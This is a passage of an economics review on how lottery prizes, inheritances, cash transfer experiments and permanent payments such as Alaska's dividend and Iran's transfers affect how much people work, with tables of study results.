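| Had earnings the year before the win | 70% | 69% |
| Had earnings one year after | 49% | 68% |
| Had earnings six years after | 33% | 57% |
| Average earnings the year before | $17,300 | $18,000 |
| Average earnings six years after | $6,800 | $15,800 |

The share of the biggest winners with any earnings fell by more than half within six years, to 33 percent. Some of them would have stopped working anyway, since their average age was 50 and a fifth were over 65. If their earnings had followed the same trend as those of small-prize winners, about 58 percent would still have had earnings after six years. So a little over half of those who would otherwise have been working still were, even though they hardly needed their wages. The group had only 43 people, so the true share could easily be much higher or lower.

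In the national data, earnings also fall less per dollar won as prizes get larger. Among people who won more than $1 million, household earnings fell by less than $1 a year for every $100 of prize money. The effect per dollar can be small even when a prize greatly reduces work, because once someone has quit, a larger prize cannot reduce their earnings any further. For the same reason, multiplying an average MPE by a very large income would predict that people lose more than they ever earned.

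Other researchers have asked winners whether they kept their jobs. These surveys are usually small, and most winners in them say they kept working. Imbens and colleagues note that one of the best known, by the sociologist H. Roy Kaplan, asked only about work just before and just after the win. Among the biggest Massachusetts winners, 49 percent still had earnings after one year but only 33 percent after four, so a survey soon after the prize would have missed many who eventually stopped.

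The General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults, asks workers whether they would continue to work if they had enough money to live as comfortably as they liked for the rest of their lives. About 70 percent usually say yes. That is somewhat higher than the share of the biggest Massachusetts winners who appear to have kept working, but the winners were older than typical workers. The question also doesn't cover how much people would work. A full-time teacher who would cut back to two days a week could truthfully say yes, even though their earnings would fall by more than half.

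Cesarini and colleagues cite a more detailed survey, in which the economists Miles Kimball and Matthew Shapiro asked people how they would respond to winning a sweepstake. The answers imply an MPE of -0.37, which is much larger in size than the Swedish lifetime estimates but smaller than the American figure of -0.52. There is therefore no obvious sign that people exaggerate how much they would go on working.

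### People who inherit money

Inheritances are much more common than lottery jackpots. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie believed that a large inheritance made the heir less useful. The economists Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen tested this idea in *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993), using American tax returns from the 1980s. A single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labor force as one who inherited less than $25,000.

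The inheritance evidence agrees with the lottery evidence that large sums make some people stop working, but it is harder to interpret. People often expect an inheritance and may choose a less demanding career years before it arrives. A study that looks only at what happens afterward will miss this and underestimate the effect. Heirs to large fortunes also differ from heirs to small ones. Golosov and colleagues point to a finding that people who will inherit in the future are already more likely to start a business. The money can hardly have caused this unless they were counting on it.

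Growing up with money could matter more than receiving it at 50, because it might affect how much effort young people put into education. Lottery studies offer a little evidence on this. In an earlier version of their paper, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2021) describe a study of American winners' children that found a parent's prize had relatively small effects on whether a child went to college. But few of the prizes were large enough to support two generations, so these children still expected to need a job.

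### Simulating a universal basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular payment to everyone, or every adult, whether or not they work. The average American prize was worth about $8,000 a year, within the $6,000 to $12,000 range of common UBI proposals. So in the 2021 version of their paper, Golosov and colleagues used the lottery results to simulate a UBI.

The effect of a universal basic income (UBI) on earnings depends on how people respond to the taxes that pay for it, so the researchers calculated bounds instead of a single forecast. Even if higher taxes did not discourage anyone from working, each dollar of UBI would lower total earnings by at least 52 cents. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, a UBI of $12,000 a year would reduce average household earnings of about $50,000 by more than $6,000. Paying for it would take an extra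 tax of about 27 percent on earnings, including 2.5 percentage points to make up for people earning less.

Leaving out the discouraging effect of taxes means assuming that a tax increase alone would not change earnings, as in the worked example, where the two effects of a wage cut canceled out. If earnings instead fall by 3 percent when take-home pay per dollar earned falls by 10 percent, a UBI lowers earnings by about as much as it pays out. With a $12,000 payment, that drop would be nearly a quarter of what the average household earns.

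So it matters a great deal where the money comes from. If machine profits paid for a UBI, the government would not have to tax wages more heavily, and a loss of around 50 cents per dollar would be the better guide, though the Swedish results suggest a smaller loss. But lottery winners cannot show what would happen to wages if everyone cut back at once. Employers short of staff might raise pay and bring some people back to work, unless they could use machines instead.

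### What lottery winners leave out

People who play the lottery may care more about money or like their jobs less than people who don't. The measurable differences are fairly small. Two years before they won, American winners earned $34,500 on average, compared with $33,000 for all taxpayers of working age, though winners were more often male and single. One of the Swedish lotteries was a savings account that paid prizes instead of interest, and about half of all Swedes held one in the late 1980s. Its winners cut their earnings by about as much as scratch-card winners did, so an unusual taste for gambling probably doesn't explain the results, at least in Sweden.

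A more serious limitation is that winners could still earn their old wage. A bookkeeper who wins $100,000 and stays at work may love bookkeeping or may just want the salary. These motives are easier to tell apart among the biggest Massachusetts winners, because their wages added so little to their income, but quitting still meant giving up real money and a place in an organization that needed them.

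Winners also live among people who work. Their friends are busy on weekdays, and new acquaintances ask what they do for a living. This may keep some winners in jobs they would leave if many of their neighbors were free on weekdays. Other winners may quit because not working sets them apart from people who have to work, and that appeal would disappear if everyone could quit.

Nearly all winners had also chosen an education and started a career expecting to need a wage. By the time they won, they had skills, colleagues and a work routine. People who knew from childhood that they would never need to earn a living might train for different work, or not train for work at all.

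## Cash transfer experiments

Lottery prizes go to people who buy tickets, often in middle age. In a cash transfer experiment, researchers choose a group to study, pay a random part of it and compare those people with the rest. They can study young adults and people with low incomes, and ask them how they spend their days. But the payments nearly always stop after a few years, so recipients know they will need a wage again.

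### The negative income tax

The US government ran the first large experiments of this kind between 1968 and 1982. They took place in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. Canada ran a similar one in Manitoba. All of them tested a negative income tax, which guarantees families a minimum income and pays them less as they earn more. If G is the guarantee, t is the reduction rate and E is the family's earnings, then

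payment = G - tE

and the payment stops once this reaches zero. The terms varied from family to family. On average, according to *The negative income tax* (1981), the guarantee was close to the poverty line, which was $6,191 a year for a family of four in 1977, and the reduction rate was 50 percent. On those terms, a family with no earnings received $6,191, a family that earned $4,000 received $4,191, and a family that earned $12,382 or more received nothing.

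Recipients worked less than the control families in nearly every comparison. The economist Gary Burtless estimated the average reduction at 119 hours a year for husbands, 93 for wives and 133 for single mothers, or roughly two to three weeks of full-time work. Single mothers already worked fewer hours than husbands, so their reductions were larger in percentage terms, at 15 to 30 percent depending on the experiment, compared with 0.5 to 9 percent for husbands. *Income Maintenance Experiments* reports that in Seattle and Denver, married men in the program were 5 percentage points less likely than those in the control group to work at all during the year, and married women were 11 points less likely.

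These reductions in work are at least partly substitution effects. For the person in the worked example, who earns $20 an hour and works 40 hours a week, a guarantee of $400 a week with a 50 percent reduction rate is equivalent to the earlier case of a $10 wage and $400 of unearned income. They cut their hours to 16, purely through the substitution effect. If they received the $400 regardless of their earnings, they would work 28 hours, and that drop would be an income effect. Researchers gave different families different guarantees and reduction rates partly to separate the two effects, but this left few families on any one set of terms.

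The results also depend on what the negative income tax replaced. If a single mother's existing welfare program took away more than 50 cents for each dollar she earned, the experiment let her keep more of each dollar. *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (2024) reexamines the data and finds that single mothers in Denver and Manitoba worked more under the negative income tax, whereas all earlier estimates had shown them working less.

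The old estimates have other weaknesses. Families got bigger payments if they reported lower earnings, so some of the apparent fall in work may be underreporting. Riddell finds that in Gary and Seattle, the families in the program differed from the control group in ways that proper randomization should have prevented. For New Jersey, Denver and Manitoba, Riddell estimates much larger responses than the usual figures. People in Manitoba also did more work at home and socialized more, so a fall in paid hours there was not simply a fall in useful activity.

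### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

The largest recent American trial did not reduce payments as recipients earned more. OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group, organized payments of $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Much of the money came from OpenAI. OpenAI cofounder Sam Altman believed that some form of basic income might be necessary as AI replaces people in jobs (Baggott, 2024, *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*).

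The participants were 21 to 40 years old and lived in or around Dallas and Chicago or in nearby smaller towns and rural counties. Their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the payments raised it by about 40 percent. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) combined surveys with employers' records and time diaries. More than 95 percent of participants answered the main surveys, a high rate for a study this long.

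| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants employed | 63% | -4.1 percentage points |
| Participant's weekly hours (zero if not working) | 30.3 | -1.3 |
| Weekly hours of participant and partner together | 40.7 | -2.5 |
| Participant's yearly income, without the payments | About $33,000 | -$1,800 |
| Household's yearly income, without the payments | $48,200 | -$3,200 |
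| Average time out of work between jobs | 7.8 months | +0.8 months |

The two groups' payments differed by $950 a month, or $11,400 a year. So for each extra dollar they received, participants' own income fell by about 16 cents and household income by about 28 cents. Partners and other adults in the household cut back about as much as the participants did, which a study of individuals alone would not measure.

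The household figure is uncertain because it depends on an adjustment. Participants reported a drop of about $4,300, or 38 cents per dollar. Vivalt and colleagues reduced this to $3,200 because a similarly broad question about participants' own income had shown a bigger drop than more detailed data did. The employment estimates also vary, with a fall of 2.3 percentage points in the surveys and 6.6 points in employers' records, which leave out some contract and gig work. The figure of 4.1 points combines both sources.

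The Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse, a US government research review service, gave this study its highest rating. It reports that, in employers' records, the gap in employment grew from 3.7 percentage points in the sixth quarter to 7.0 in the eleventh. It also reports a $1,141 drop in earnings in the eleventh quarter alone, which is hard to reconcile with the revised paper's estimate of $1,700 a year, also from employers' records. The review used a 2025 version of the study, so the earnings estimate has apparently changed a lot between versions, although the direction of the effect has not.

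Most of the reduction came from people not working rather than working shorter weeks. This may reflect the jobs available more than what people wanted. At the start of the study, 44 percent of employed participants wanted to work more or fewer hours than they did. Someone who wants a four-day week at a warehouse that offers only five-day weeks may have to choose between five days and none. People who were better off at the start reduced their income more, as in the American lottery data.

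### What recipients did with the time

Vivalt and colleagues asked participants to fill in two diaries in most months, one for a random weekday and one for a random weekend day. In a phone app, participants recorded what they did in each 15-minute block of the full 24 hours and who was with them. Work fell by about 1.4 hours a week in the diaries, close to the 1.3 hours in the surveys.

Recipients spent the largest part of the freed time on leisure and some of it on travel other than commuting. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise, looking for work or improving their skills, and the data rule out even small increases in several of these. Nor did they spend much more time with friends or children. The only clear change in whom they spent time with was that they saw their boss less, and the researchers checked so many categories that even this could be due to chance.

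Recipients did not get better jobs, although a common argument for unearned income is that it lets people hold out for one. The researchers asked about 35 features of work, including benefits, training, fairness and the predictability of shifts, and found no overall improvement. Average pay was 13 cents an hour lower, and the data rule out a rise of more than 58 cents. Recipients did stay out of work a little longer between jobs. They were more likely to have applied for a job recently, though they sent fewer applications. Perhaps better jobs were not available to people with their qualifications, however long they searched.

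Recipients became more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but they did not start significantly more businesses. A rise of up to 2.5 percentage points could have gone undetected, and the effect seemed to grow by the third year. The businesses were small; one person printed T-shirts and another bought a vending machine for an apartment block. Education did not change significantly. Recipients in their twenties may have studied a little more, which might explain part of their larger reduction in work, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

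These results count against the idea that people who leave paid work will mostly replace it with other productive activity. But 1.3 hours a week is too little time for a degree or a serious business, and the average obscures the minority who stopped working and had whole weeks free. If one recipient in 25 spends 33 extra hours a week writing a novel, the average rises by only 1.3 hours, and the change may not show up in a survey about leisure and self-improvement.

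Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second year the difference had shrunk and was no longer significant. They presumably valued the free time, since they gave up pay to have it, but it didn't make them more satisfied with their lives for long.

### Finland and Germany

In a trial that ran throughout 2017 and 2018, the Finnish government replaced the basic unemployment benefit of 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people with €560 a month, about the same amount. Everyone else on the benefit formed the control group. Recipients no longer had to look for work, and they kept the €560 if they found a job. An unemployed person therefore became no richer but gained more by taking work, so the trial mainly tests a substitution effect.

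The trial had little effect on employment, and *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) cites its main study as finding none. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but by then stricter rules for the unemployed had come into force and affected the two groups differently. The money did not make recipients stop looking for work when they were no longer required to. Letting them keep the money if they found work did not bring many into jobs either, perhaps because a shortage of suitable jobs or poor health held them back more than the loss of benefits did.

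The German trial is closer to the American one. A charity called Mein Grundeinkommen ("my basic income") paid €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. More than two million people applied. The researchers chose participants aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month, and left out the long-term unemployed, whose benefits the payments would have reduced. They sorted the participants into blocks of about 32 similar people and picked two from each block at random to receive the money. The analysis compares 107 recipients with 1,580 others.

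Bernhard and colleagues found almost no change in the share of people with a job. Some recipients appear to have moved from full-time to part-time work, and weekly hours fell by 1.3, but both changes could be due to chance. Recipients spent less time looking for other jobs and sent fewer applications, so in Germany too, security didn't lead people to search harder for something better. About 3 percent more recipients were in education or training, but this could also be due to chance.

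The effects on well-being were much larger than in America. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, find that an index of mental health and well-being rose by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 65th. According to the paper's March 2026 update, an average of 91 percent of the gain remained 18 months after the last payment, though a statement from WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) gives the figure as around 80 percent. Each week, recipients spent 1.3 more hours with friends and slept 1.2 to 2.5 hours more. They saved about a third of the money and gave away 7 or 8 percent.

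Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the American payments did less for well-being because each supported a household of three on average, while every German recipient lived alone at the start and decided alone how to use the money. German health insurance and a stronger safety net may also have helped. This is plausible, but nobody randomized household size or health insurance. The Americans were poorer, so one might have expected the money to do more for them. German recipients may also have reported higher well-being out of gratitude for winning a scarce place in a well-known experiment, though gratitude is less likely to explain the answers they gave 18 months after the money stopped.

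### Long-term payments in Kenya

The charity GiveDirectly began a much longer trial in rural Kenya in 2018. It covers whole villages, so a recipient's neighbors receive money too. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, randomly divided 295 villages into four groups:

| Villages | What each adult receives |
|---|---|
| 44 | About $22.50 a month for 12 years |
| 80 | The same monthly payment for 2 years |
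| 71 | About $500 at once, in two installments |
| 100 (control group) | Nothing |

The monthly payment is small even by local standards. *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* puts the extreme poverty line in Kenya at $33 a month. The published results come from surveys in late 2019 and early 2020, when people in all three paid groups had received similar amounts. The two monthly groups differed only in that one expected ten more years of payments.

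In the villages with 12-year payments, households did not work less overall. They did fewer hours of paid farm work and slightly more in their own businesses, mostly small shops. The number of businesses rose by 14 percent, and their profits, without counting the family's own labor as a cost, rose by about half. People also ate better and reported less depression.

Because everyone in a village received money, this trial can show effects that lottery studies and small pilots can't. Wages for farm and construction work rose as villagers stopped working for others, and workers from outside the village seem to have taken their place. If a whole country received the payments, fewer outsiders would be available to replace them.

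The villagers could work for themselves partly because the money raised what an hour of their work could earn. A woman who can't afford to stock a shop has to weed other people's fields. If a payment lets her buy the first sacks of rice and sugar, her time becomes more valuable, and this incentive to work more offsets the income effect. Lottery winners in Stockholm or Dallas seldom face such a simple obstacle. Knight (2026), in a news item for the Basic Income Earth Network, reports that a review of 72 cash programs in poorer countries also found that people worked more on average.

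### Basic income for artists in Ireland

Paying artists is an interesting test because many of them already want to do work that pays badly. From 2022 to 2025, the Irish government gave 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 a week. According to King's College London's *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists points at how governments could help*, about 8,200 people entered the draw for the payments. The control group was 996 artists who did not receive the money but agreed to answer the same surveys.

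The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts* reports that after two years, recipients spent 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the control group. Novara Media's *Ireland’s Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* adds that they did 3.5 fewer hours of other work and had finished 3.9 more pieces in the previous six months. On these figures, recipients worked 7.5 more hours a week in total. In the earlier model, they have a high b, meaning they get a lot out of an hour of work apart from the money. The payment let them replace some of their other work with creative work.

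The size of the increase is doubtful, though. King's College London puts it at up to four extra hours a week, apparently from a later cost-benefit analysis. If that is right, the recipients worked about as much as before and mainly changed what they did. They also reported their own hours to a government that was deciding whether to continue the scheme, which gave them a reason to remember their studio time as productive.

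The change in income is better evidence that they made something other people wanted. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over 100 million in social* reports that recipients' monthly income from the arts rose by more than €500, while RTÉ puts the fall in their other earnings at about €280. Excluding the payment itself, they therefore earned at least €220 a month more, whereas recipients' earnings in Texas and Illinois fell. Some of the extra arts income may have come from public grants rather than audiences. The cost-benefit analysis valued the public's additional enjoyment of the arts at €16.9 million, while the pilot's net cost was almost €72 million. Most of the estimated benefit, nearly €80 million, came from the artists' own well-being.

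Ireland has since made the program permanent. Smithsonian Magazine's *Ireland Makes a Program Offering Basic Income for Artists Permanent* reported that 2,000 artists would receive payments, with applications due to open in September 2026. The trial shows what unearned income can do for people who already have work they would rather be doing, but it is weak evidence about everyone else. The diaries from the American trial suggest that most people have no such work in mind.

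### Why the results differ

| Trial | Recipients | Length | Change in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch | 1,000 people on low incomes | 3 years | 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | 2 years | No clear change |
| Germany | 107 people living alone | 3 years | 1.3 fewer hours a week (could be chance) |
| Kenya | Adults in 44 villages | 12 years | Same hours, more self-employment |
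| Ireland | 2,000 artists | 3 years | More art, less other work |

The German and American trials have the same best estimate for the effect on hours worked, though people often contrast them as if work held up in Germany and fell in the United States. Only the American result is statistically significant, because that trial had nearly ten times as many recipients. In Germany, plausible effects range from 3.3 fewer hours a week to 0.6 more. WU Vienna said that the German data do not support the idea that people stop working once they are financially secure, and that experts had expected a much larger effect.

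The same goes for employment. Bernhard and colleagues can rule out changes of more than about 5 percentage points in either direction, but employment fell by 4.1 points in the American trial, and the German trial could easily have missed a fall that size. The cost of employing the German recipients, a measure of their pay that includes taxes and social insurance, fell by about 12 cents for each euro they received, while the American participants' own income fell by 16 cents per dollar. The German trial supports the claim that few people quit when they receive €1,200 a month for three years, but it is too small to show that Germans respond less than Americans.

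Local rules may explain why the reductions took different forms. German law gives many employees a right to shorter hours, so they can cut back without quitting. Many low-paid American jobs don't offer that choice. The German participants were not living with partners when the trial began, whereas partners accounted for about half of the hours that American couples gave up. The German estimate therefore leaves out how partners respond, which would matter if a whole population received the money.

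Finland's experiment differs because the payment replaced a benefit of the same size, so people without jobs received hardly any extra money. The result is therefore not evidence that unearned income doesn't reduce work. It does suggest that changing the reward for work has little effect on the long-term unemployed, at least over two years.

Poverty explains the contrast with Kenya better than the length of the payments does, since people in the villages with two-year payments did not work less either. Within rich countries, smaller payments may also have effects too small to detect. Vivalt and colleagues mention a program in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for less than a year, and another that gave new mothers $333 a month for six years. Neither program had a statistically significant effect on employment. If earnings fall by 16 cents per dollar received, a mother who receives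 $333 a month would earn about $53 less each month, which normal variation in pay could hide.

### Can a payment that ends predict a permanent one?

Standard theory predicts that a temporary payment will have little effect on work. An extra $950 a month for three years adds up to $34,200, which is not much over a lifetime. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that someone who spread the money evenly over the rest of their life would save about 90 percent of it and use only about $95 more a month. They might earn $30 a month less as a result. If the payment were permanent, they could use all $950 every month, and their earnings might fall by $300. On this reasoning, a three-year trial greatly understates the effect of a permanent payment.

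But household earnings fell by about $270 a month, far more than $30, and net worth barely changed. Participants seem to have treated the payment as income to use now, either because they had urgent needs or because a monthly payment feels like a wage. Their response may therefore be a reasonable guide to how people would respond to a permanent payment of the same size. There is some doubt about this because participants' reported spending, lower earnings and savings leave 44 cents of every dollar unexplained. The researchers think participants forgot or underreported purchases, as people usually do in surveys. The Germans saved a third of their payments, so the difference between their responses to a temporary and a permanent payment is probably larger.

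Even people who spend all the money as it arrives have a reason to keep their jobs if they will need them in three years. A nurse who stops working loses seniority and may have to explain the time away to an employer. The timing of the effects fits this explanation. In America, the gap in work grew during the second and third years but seemed to narrow near the end, when recipients were also looking harder for jobs. In Germany, earnings dipped mainly between the seventh and the twenty-fourth month. People may need time to adjust to having the money and then start preparing for life without it, whereas a permanent payment would let them keep adjusting.

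Short trials can also overstate how much people would cut their work. A parent who wants one year at home with a baby, or a worker who wants to retrain, may do it during the three years when the money makes it possible. The trial then records a large drop in work that would be spread over several decades if the payment were permanent. This problem was stronger in the negative income tax experiments because the reduction rate halved the reward for work for only a few years, and people take more time off when that reward is temporarily low than when it is always low. These experiments could thus overstate the substitution effect of a permanent program while understating its income effect. In the Seattle-Denver experiment, families enrolled for five years cut their hours more than those enrolled for three, which suggests that on balance the shorter payments understated the response.

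Of the recent trials, only the Kenyan one randomized how long payments would last, and the expected duration seems to have influenced the kind of work people did more than the amount. Villages with 12-year payments gained about ten businesses each, compared with about three in villages with two-year payments, though the difference could be due to chance. Recipients promised 12 years of payments put much more money into savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot. They had time to save for a large purchase and could expect their neighbors to remain good customers. People who received $500 at once started even more businesses, so having enough money at once mattered at least as much as a long guarantee. Banerjee and colleagues warn against using short pilots to predict the effects of long-term policies.

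For adults in rich countries, short trials of unconditional payments most likely understate how much permanent payments would reduce work. The trials don't measure by how much, and they provide the least evidence about people who have not yet chosen a career. The Kenyan trial includes a few such people. In the villages with 12-year payments, teenagers aged 15 to 17 learned at the start that they would receive the money from age 18. They could take it into account when deciding how long to stay in school and what work to look for, although at $22.50 a month they still expected to need to earn a living.

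## Permanent payments to whole populations

Unlike most cash experiments, the payments made by a few governments and an American Indian tribe go to nearly everyone and have no planned end. When people's neighbors get the money too, working less may come to seem normal. Recipients' spending can also create jobs nearby.

The ideal test would be a country that paid everyone enough to live on and had no outside workers to do the jobs its people gave up. No such country exists, but each of these places meets some of these conditions.

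| Place | Payment | Who receives it | Outside workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | $1,606 in 2019 | Nearly all residents | Can move in from other states |
| Eastern Cherokee | About $5,000 a year | All members of the tribe | Most people in the area |
| Iran | At first about $45 a month | Nearly all Iranians | Relatively few |
| Kuwait | Often a government salary | Citizens | About 85% of all workers |

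### The Alaska dividend

When oil money reached Alaska in the 1970s, legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million. Voters then set up the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil royalties. Since 1982, the state has paid out some of the returns as an equal yearly dividend to almost everyone who has lived there for a year, including children. Each recipient got $1,606 in 2019, or about $31 a week. The 2026 payment was $1,200. In *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, White (2026) reports a financial advisor's suggestion to spend a third, save a third and splurge with the rest.

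Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, wanted to know how much Alaskans would have worked without the dividend. They had no control group within the state, so they used a method called synthetic control, which builds an artificial Alaska out of other states. Each state gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers chose weights that made the mixture resemble the real Alaska before 1982 in its employment, industries and people's age, sex and education. In any later year,

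effect = Alaska's rate - (w₁ · rate in state 1 + w₂ · rate in state 2 + ...)

Suppose that 64 percent of Alaskans had jobs before the dividend, compared with 60 percent in one state and 68 percent in another. The average of the two states matches Alaska. If that average later rises to 66 percent while Alaska reaches only 65, the dividend's estimated effect is a 1 percentage point loss in employment. The actual comparison for employment combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

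Jones and Marinescu repeated the exercise 1,836 times, pretending that the dividend had started in other states or other years, to see how large a gap could arise by chance. The gap in employment was bigger than the real one in about 94 percent of these repetitions, but the gap in part-time work was bigger in only 2 percent.

| Outcome, 1982–2014 | Estimated effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
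| Share of people with a job | +0.1 percentage points | -3.0 to +3.3 |
| Share of people working part time | +1.8 percentage points | +0.4 to +3.2 |
| Weekly hours of people with a job | -0.8 | -1.8 to +0.2 |

About 10 percent of Alaskans worked part time before the dividend, so the increase is substantial. It was largest among married women, at 3.5 percentage points. The evidence is mixed on the obvious explanation, that some people moved from full-time to part-time jobs. When Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with the same mixture of states for both employment and part-time work, employment rose by 3.2 points and part-time work by only 1.1, which would mean that full-time work increased too. When they compared Alaska with Washington alone, the effect on part-time work was close to zero.

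The gap in part-time work was small in the first few years and grew later, as one would expect if habits changed slowly. But the researchers had only five years of data from before the dividend, and a mixture that matched Alaska in 1980 may be a poor guide to how Alaska would have looked in 2010.

### Can spending the dividend create jobs?

The lottery studies suggest that Alaska's payments should have reduced employment. An average household received about $3,960 a year, which Jones and Marinescu value at about $119,000 over a lifetime. In Sweden, each $140,000 in lottery winnings lowered the winner's chance of working by 2 percentage points. At that rate, Alaska's payments should have lowered people's chance of working by about 1.7 points.

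Jones and Marinescu argue that jobs created by the dividend offset much of this income effect. When Alaskans spend their checks at restaurants and hair salons, these businesses need more staff. Other research on government spending suggests how many. The average dividend was $1,495 in 2010 dollars. If people spend half of it, 69 percent of that spending stays in the state and each $100,000 supports 1.9 jobs, then

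jobs per resident = 1,495 × 0.5 × 0.69 × 1.9 / 100,000 = 0.01

That is one extra job for every 100 people, which turns the predicted loss of 1.7 points into a loss of 0.7.

The argument is reasonable, but the Alaskan data can't confirm it, because the plausible range for the change in employment includes losses of 0.7 and 1.7 points as well as a gain. The predicted loss is also probably too large, because it counts the dividends of a full 79-year life. Someone aged 40 has about half of those payments left, worth around $90,000 per household, and the same calculation predicts a loss of 1.3 points for that amount.

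A more direct test is to compare industries. Extra local spending should help businesses that sell to Alaskans more than those that sell to the rest of the world. Jones and Marinescu found that employment fell in industries that trade outside the state and hardly changed in local ones. But their artificial Alaska matched the real one very poorly in these industries even before 1982, and they call the result only suggestive.

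A study by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn compared Alaskans with each other, using differences in family size and in the dividend from year to year, and found that larger payments did reduce working hours. Both studies could be right, because comparing Alaskans with each other leaves out any jobs that the dividend creates for all of them.

Alaska's fund earns money from a wide range of investments, so the dividend brings new spending into the state. If Alaskans paid for it through higher taxes, much of that spending would only replace spending taxpayers had to cut. The dividend is also small enough for people to regard as a yearly bonus. In a 2017 survey, 55 percent of Alaskans said it had no effect on people's willingness to work, while 21 percent said the effect was positive and 16 percent said it was negative.

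### Casino payments to the Eastern Cherokee

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in western North Carolina in 1996 and shares part of the profits among its members. *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* reports that every member gets a share, regardless of age or work status. The payments have averaged about $5,000 a year, according to *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes*.

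By chance, researchers had started following Cherokee and non-Cherokee children in the area four years before the casino opened. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2010) used these records in *Parents' incomes and children's outcomes* to study the money's effects. Jones and Marinescu report that Akee and colleagues found no effect on how much parents worked. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year gave children about one more year of schooling by age 21. It also lowered 16- and 17-year-olds' chance of committing a minor crime by 22 percent. Akee and colleagues think better parenting is a likely reason.

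So growing up with unearned income did not stop these children from getting an education. But they had a financial reason to finish high school, because the tribe holds children's payments until they turn 18 and makes those who have not graduated wait until 21. They also needed to earn a living, since few people can live on $5,000 a year.

The result for parents is harder to interpret because the casino created jobs as well as payments. The new jobs could have offset a drop in people's willingness to work. Comparing Cherokee and non-Cherokee families near the casino helps separate these effects, but only if both groups had similar access to the jobs. Members of the tribe also make up too little of the region's workforce to show how wages change when a whole population receives money.

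### Iran's national cash transfer

Iran's payments were much larger relative to people's incomes, with an average household receiving two-thirds of the minimum wage. For decades the government had kept energy so cheap that gasoline cost about 10 cents a liter. In December 2010 it raised the prices of fuel, utilities and bread, and began paying 455,000 rials (then about $45) a month for every person. *Universal Basic Income by Default* (Karshenas and Tabatabai, 2019) explains that the government had intended to leave out richer households, but so many people objected to how officials had classified them that the government decided to pay everyone.

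Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018), in *Cash transfers and labor supply*, found no overall fall in work from Iran's cash transfers. They first compared changes in work between households paid from the start and the roughly 30 percent that registered too late to be paid in the first three months. They then compared poorer and richer households. The same payment matters more to a poor family, so if unearned income made people work less, the poor should have cut back most. After subtracting higher energy bills, the transfers equaled 44.3 percent of income for the poorest fifth of Iranians and 3.2 percent for the richest, according to IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?* (2018).

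Recipients didn't work less, and women and self-employed men worked somewhat more. The money may have paid for childcare or helped small businesses grow, much as it did in Kenya. Young people were an exception. In an earlier version of the study by Mostafavi Dehzooei, young employees worked about nine fewer hours a week once they started receiving money. Some may have studied instead, but the sample was too small to establish this.

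These results are evidence against a collapse in work, but they don't rule out a moderate fall. In the earlier version's comparison of early and late recipients, the transfer increased the work of men aged 30 to 64 by an estimated 1.3 hours a week, with a margin of error from about 3 hours less to 5.6 hours more. Late registrants also knew that money was coming and could have worked less before it arrived, although Mostafavi Dehzooei argues that poor families could not borrow enough to do so.

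Both comparisons are between people who lived through the same changes, so neither can show an effect that reached everyone, such as a new attitude toward work. Comparing Iran before and after 2010 doesn't solve this problem, because international sanctions tightened in 2011 and damaged the economy. For example, Karshenas and Tabatabai note that the share of women in the labor force fell from 12.1 percent in 2009 to 10.0 percent in 2011. They suggest that paying the money to heads of household, who were mostly men, may have reinforced traditional roles. But the sanctions may also have contributed, and participation was already falling before the program began.

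Iran never promised to protect the payment from inflation. The payment had lost about 70 percent of its value by 2017 and about 90 percent by the end of 2018. Iranians who expected such a loss had little reason to treat the money as permanent income. Many recipients also gained less than the full amount, because they paid for part of it through higher prices.

### Government jobs in the Gulf

The citizens of oil-rich Gulf states come closest to living on income from an asset. The economist Hazem Beblawi described such countries as rentier states in 1987. According to the Belfer Center's summary (2026), rents come from outside the country, take little work to generate and go mainly to the government. The center also reports that taxes in the Gulf bring in less than 5 percent of GDP, compared with about 25 percent in advanced economies.

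Gulf governments distribute much of this income through jobs. Official figures from Kuwait, published by GLMM, a research program on Gulf labor markets and migration, illustrate this.

| Workers in Kuwait, early 2025 | Kuwaitis | Foreigners | Kuwaiti share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 377,000 | 100,000 | 79% |
| Private sector | 73,000 | 1,662,000 | 4% |
| Others, mainly domestic workers | 0 | 745,000 | 0% |
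| Total | 450,000 | 2,507,000 | 15% |

So the government employs about 84 percent of Kuwaitis who have a job. GPA's *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026) reports 80.1 percent for June 2026, based on a different set of records.

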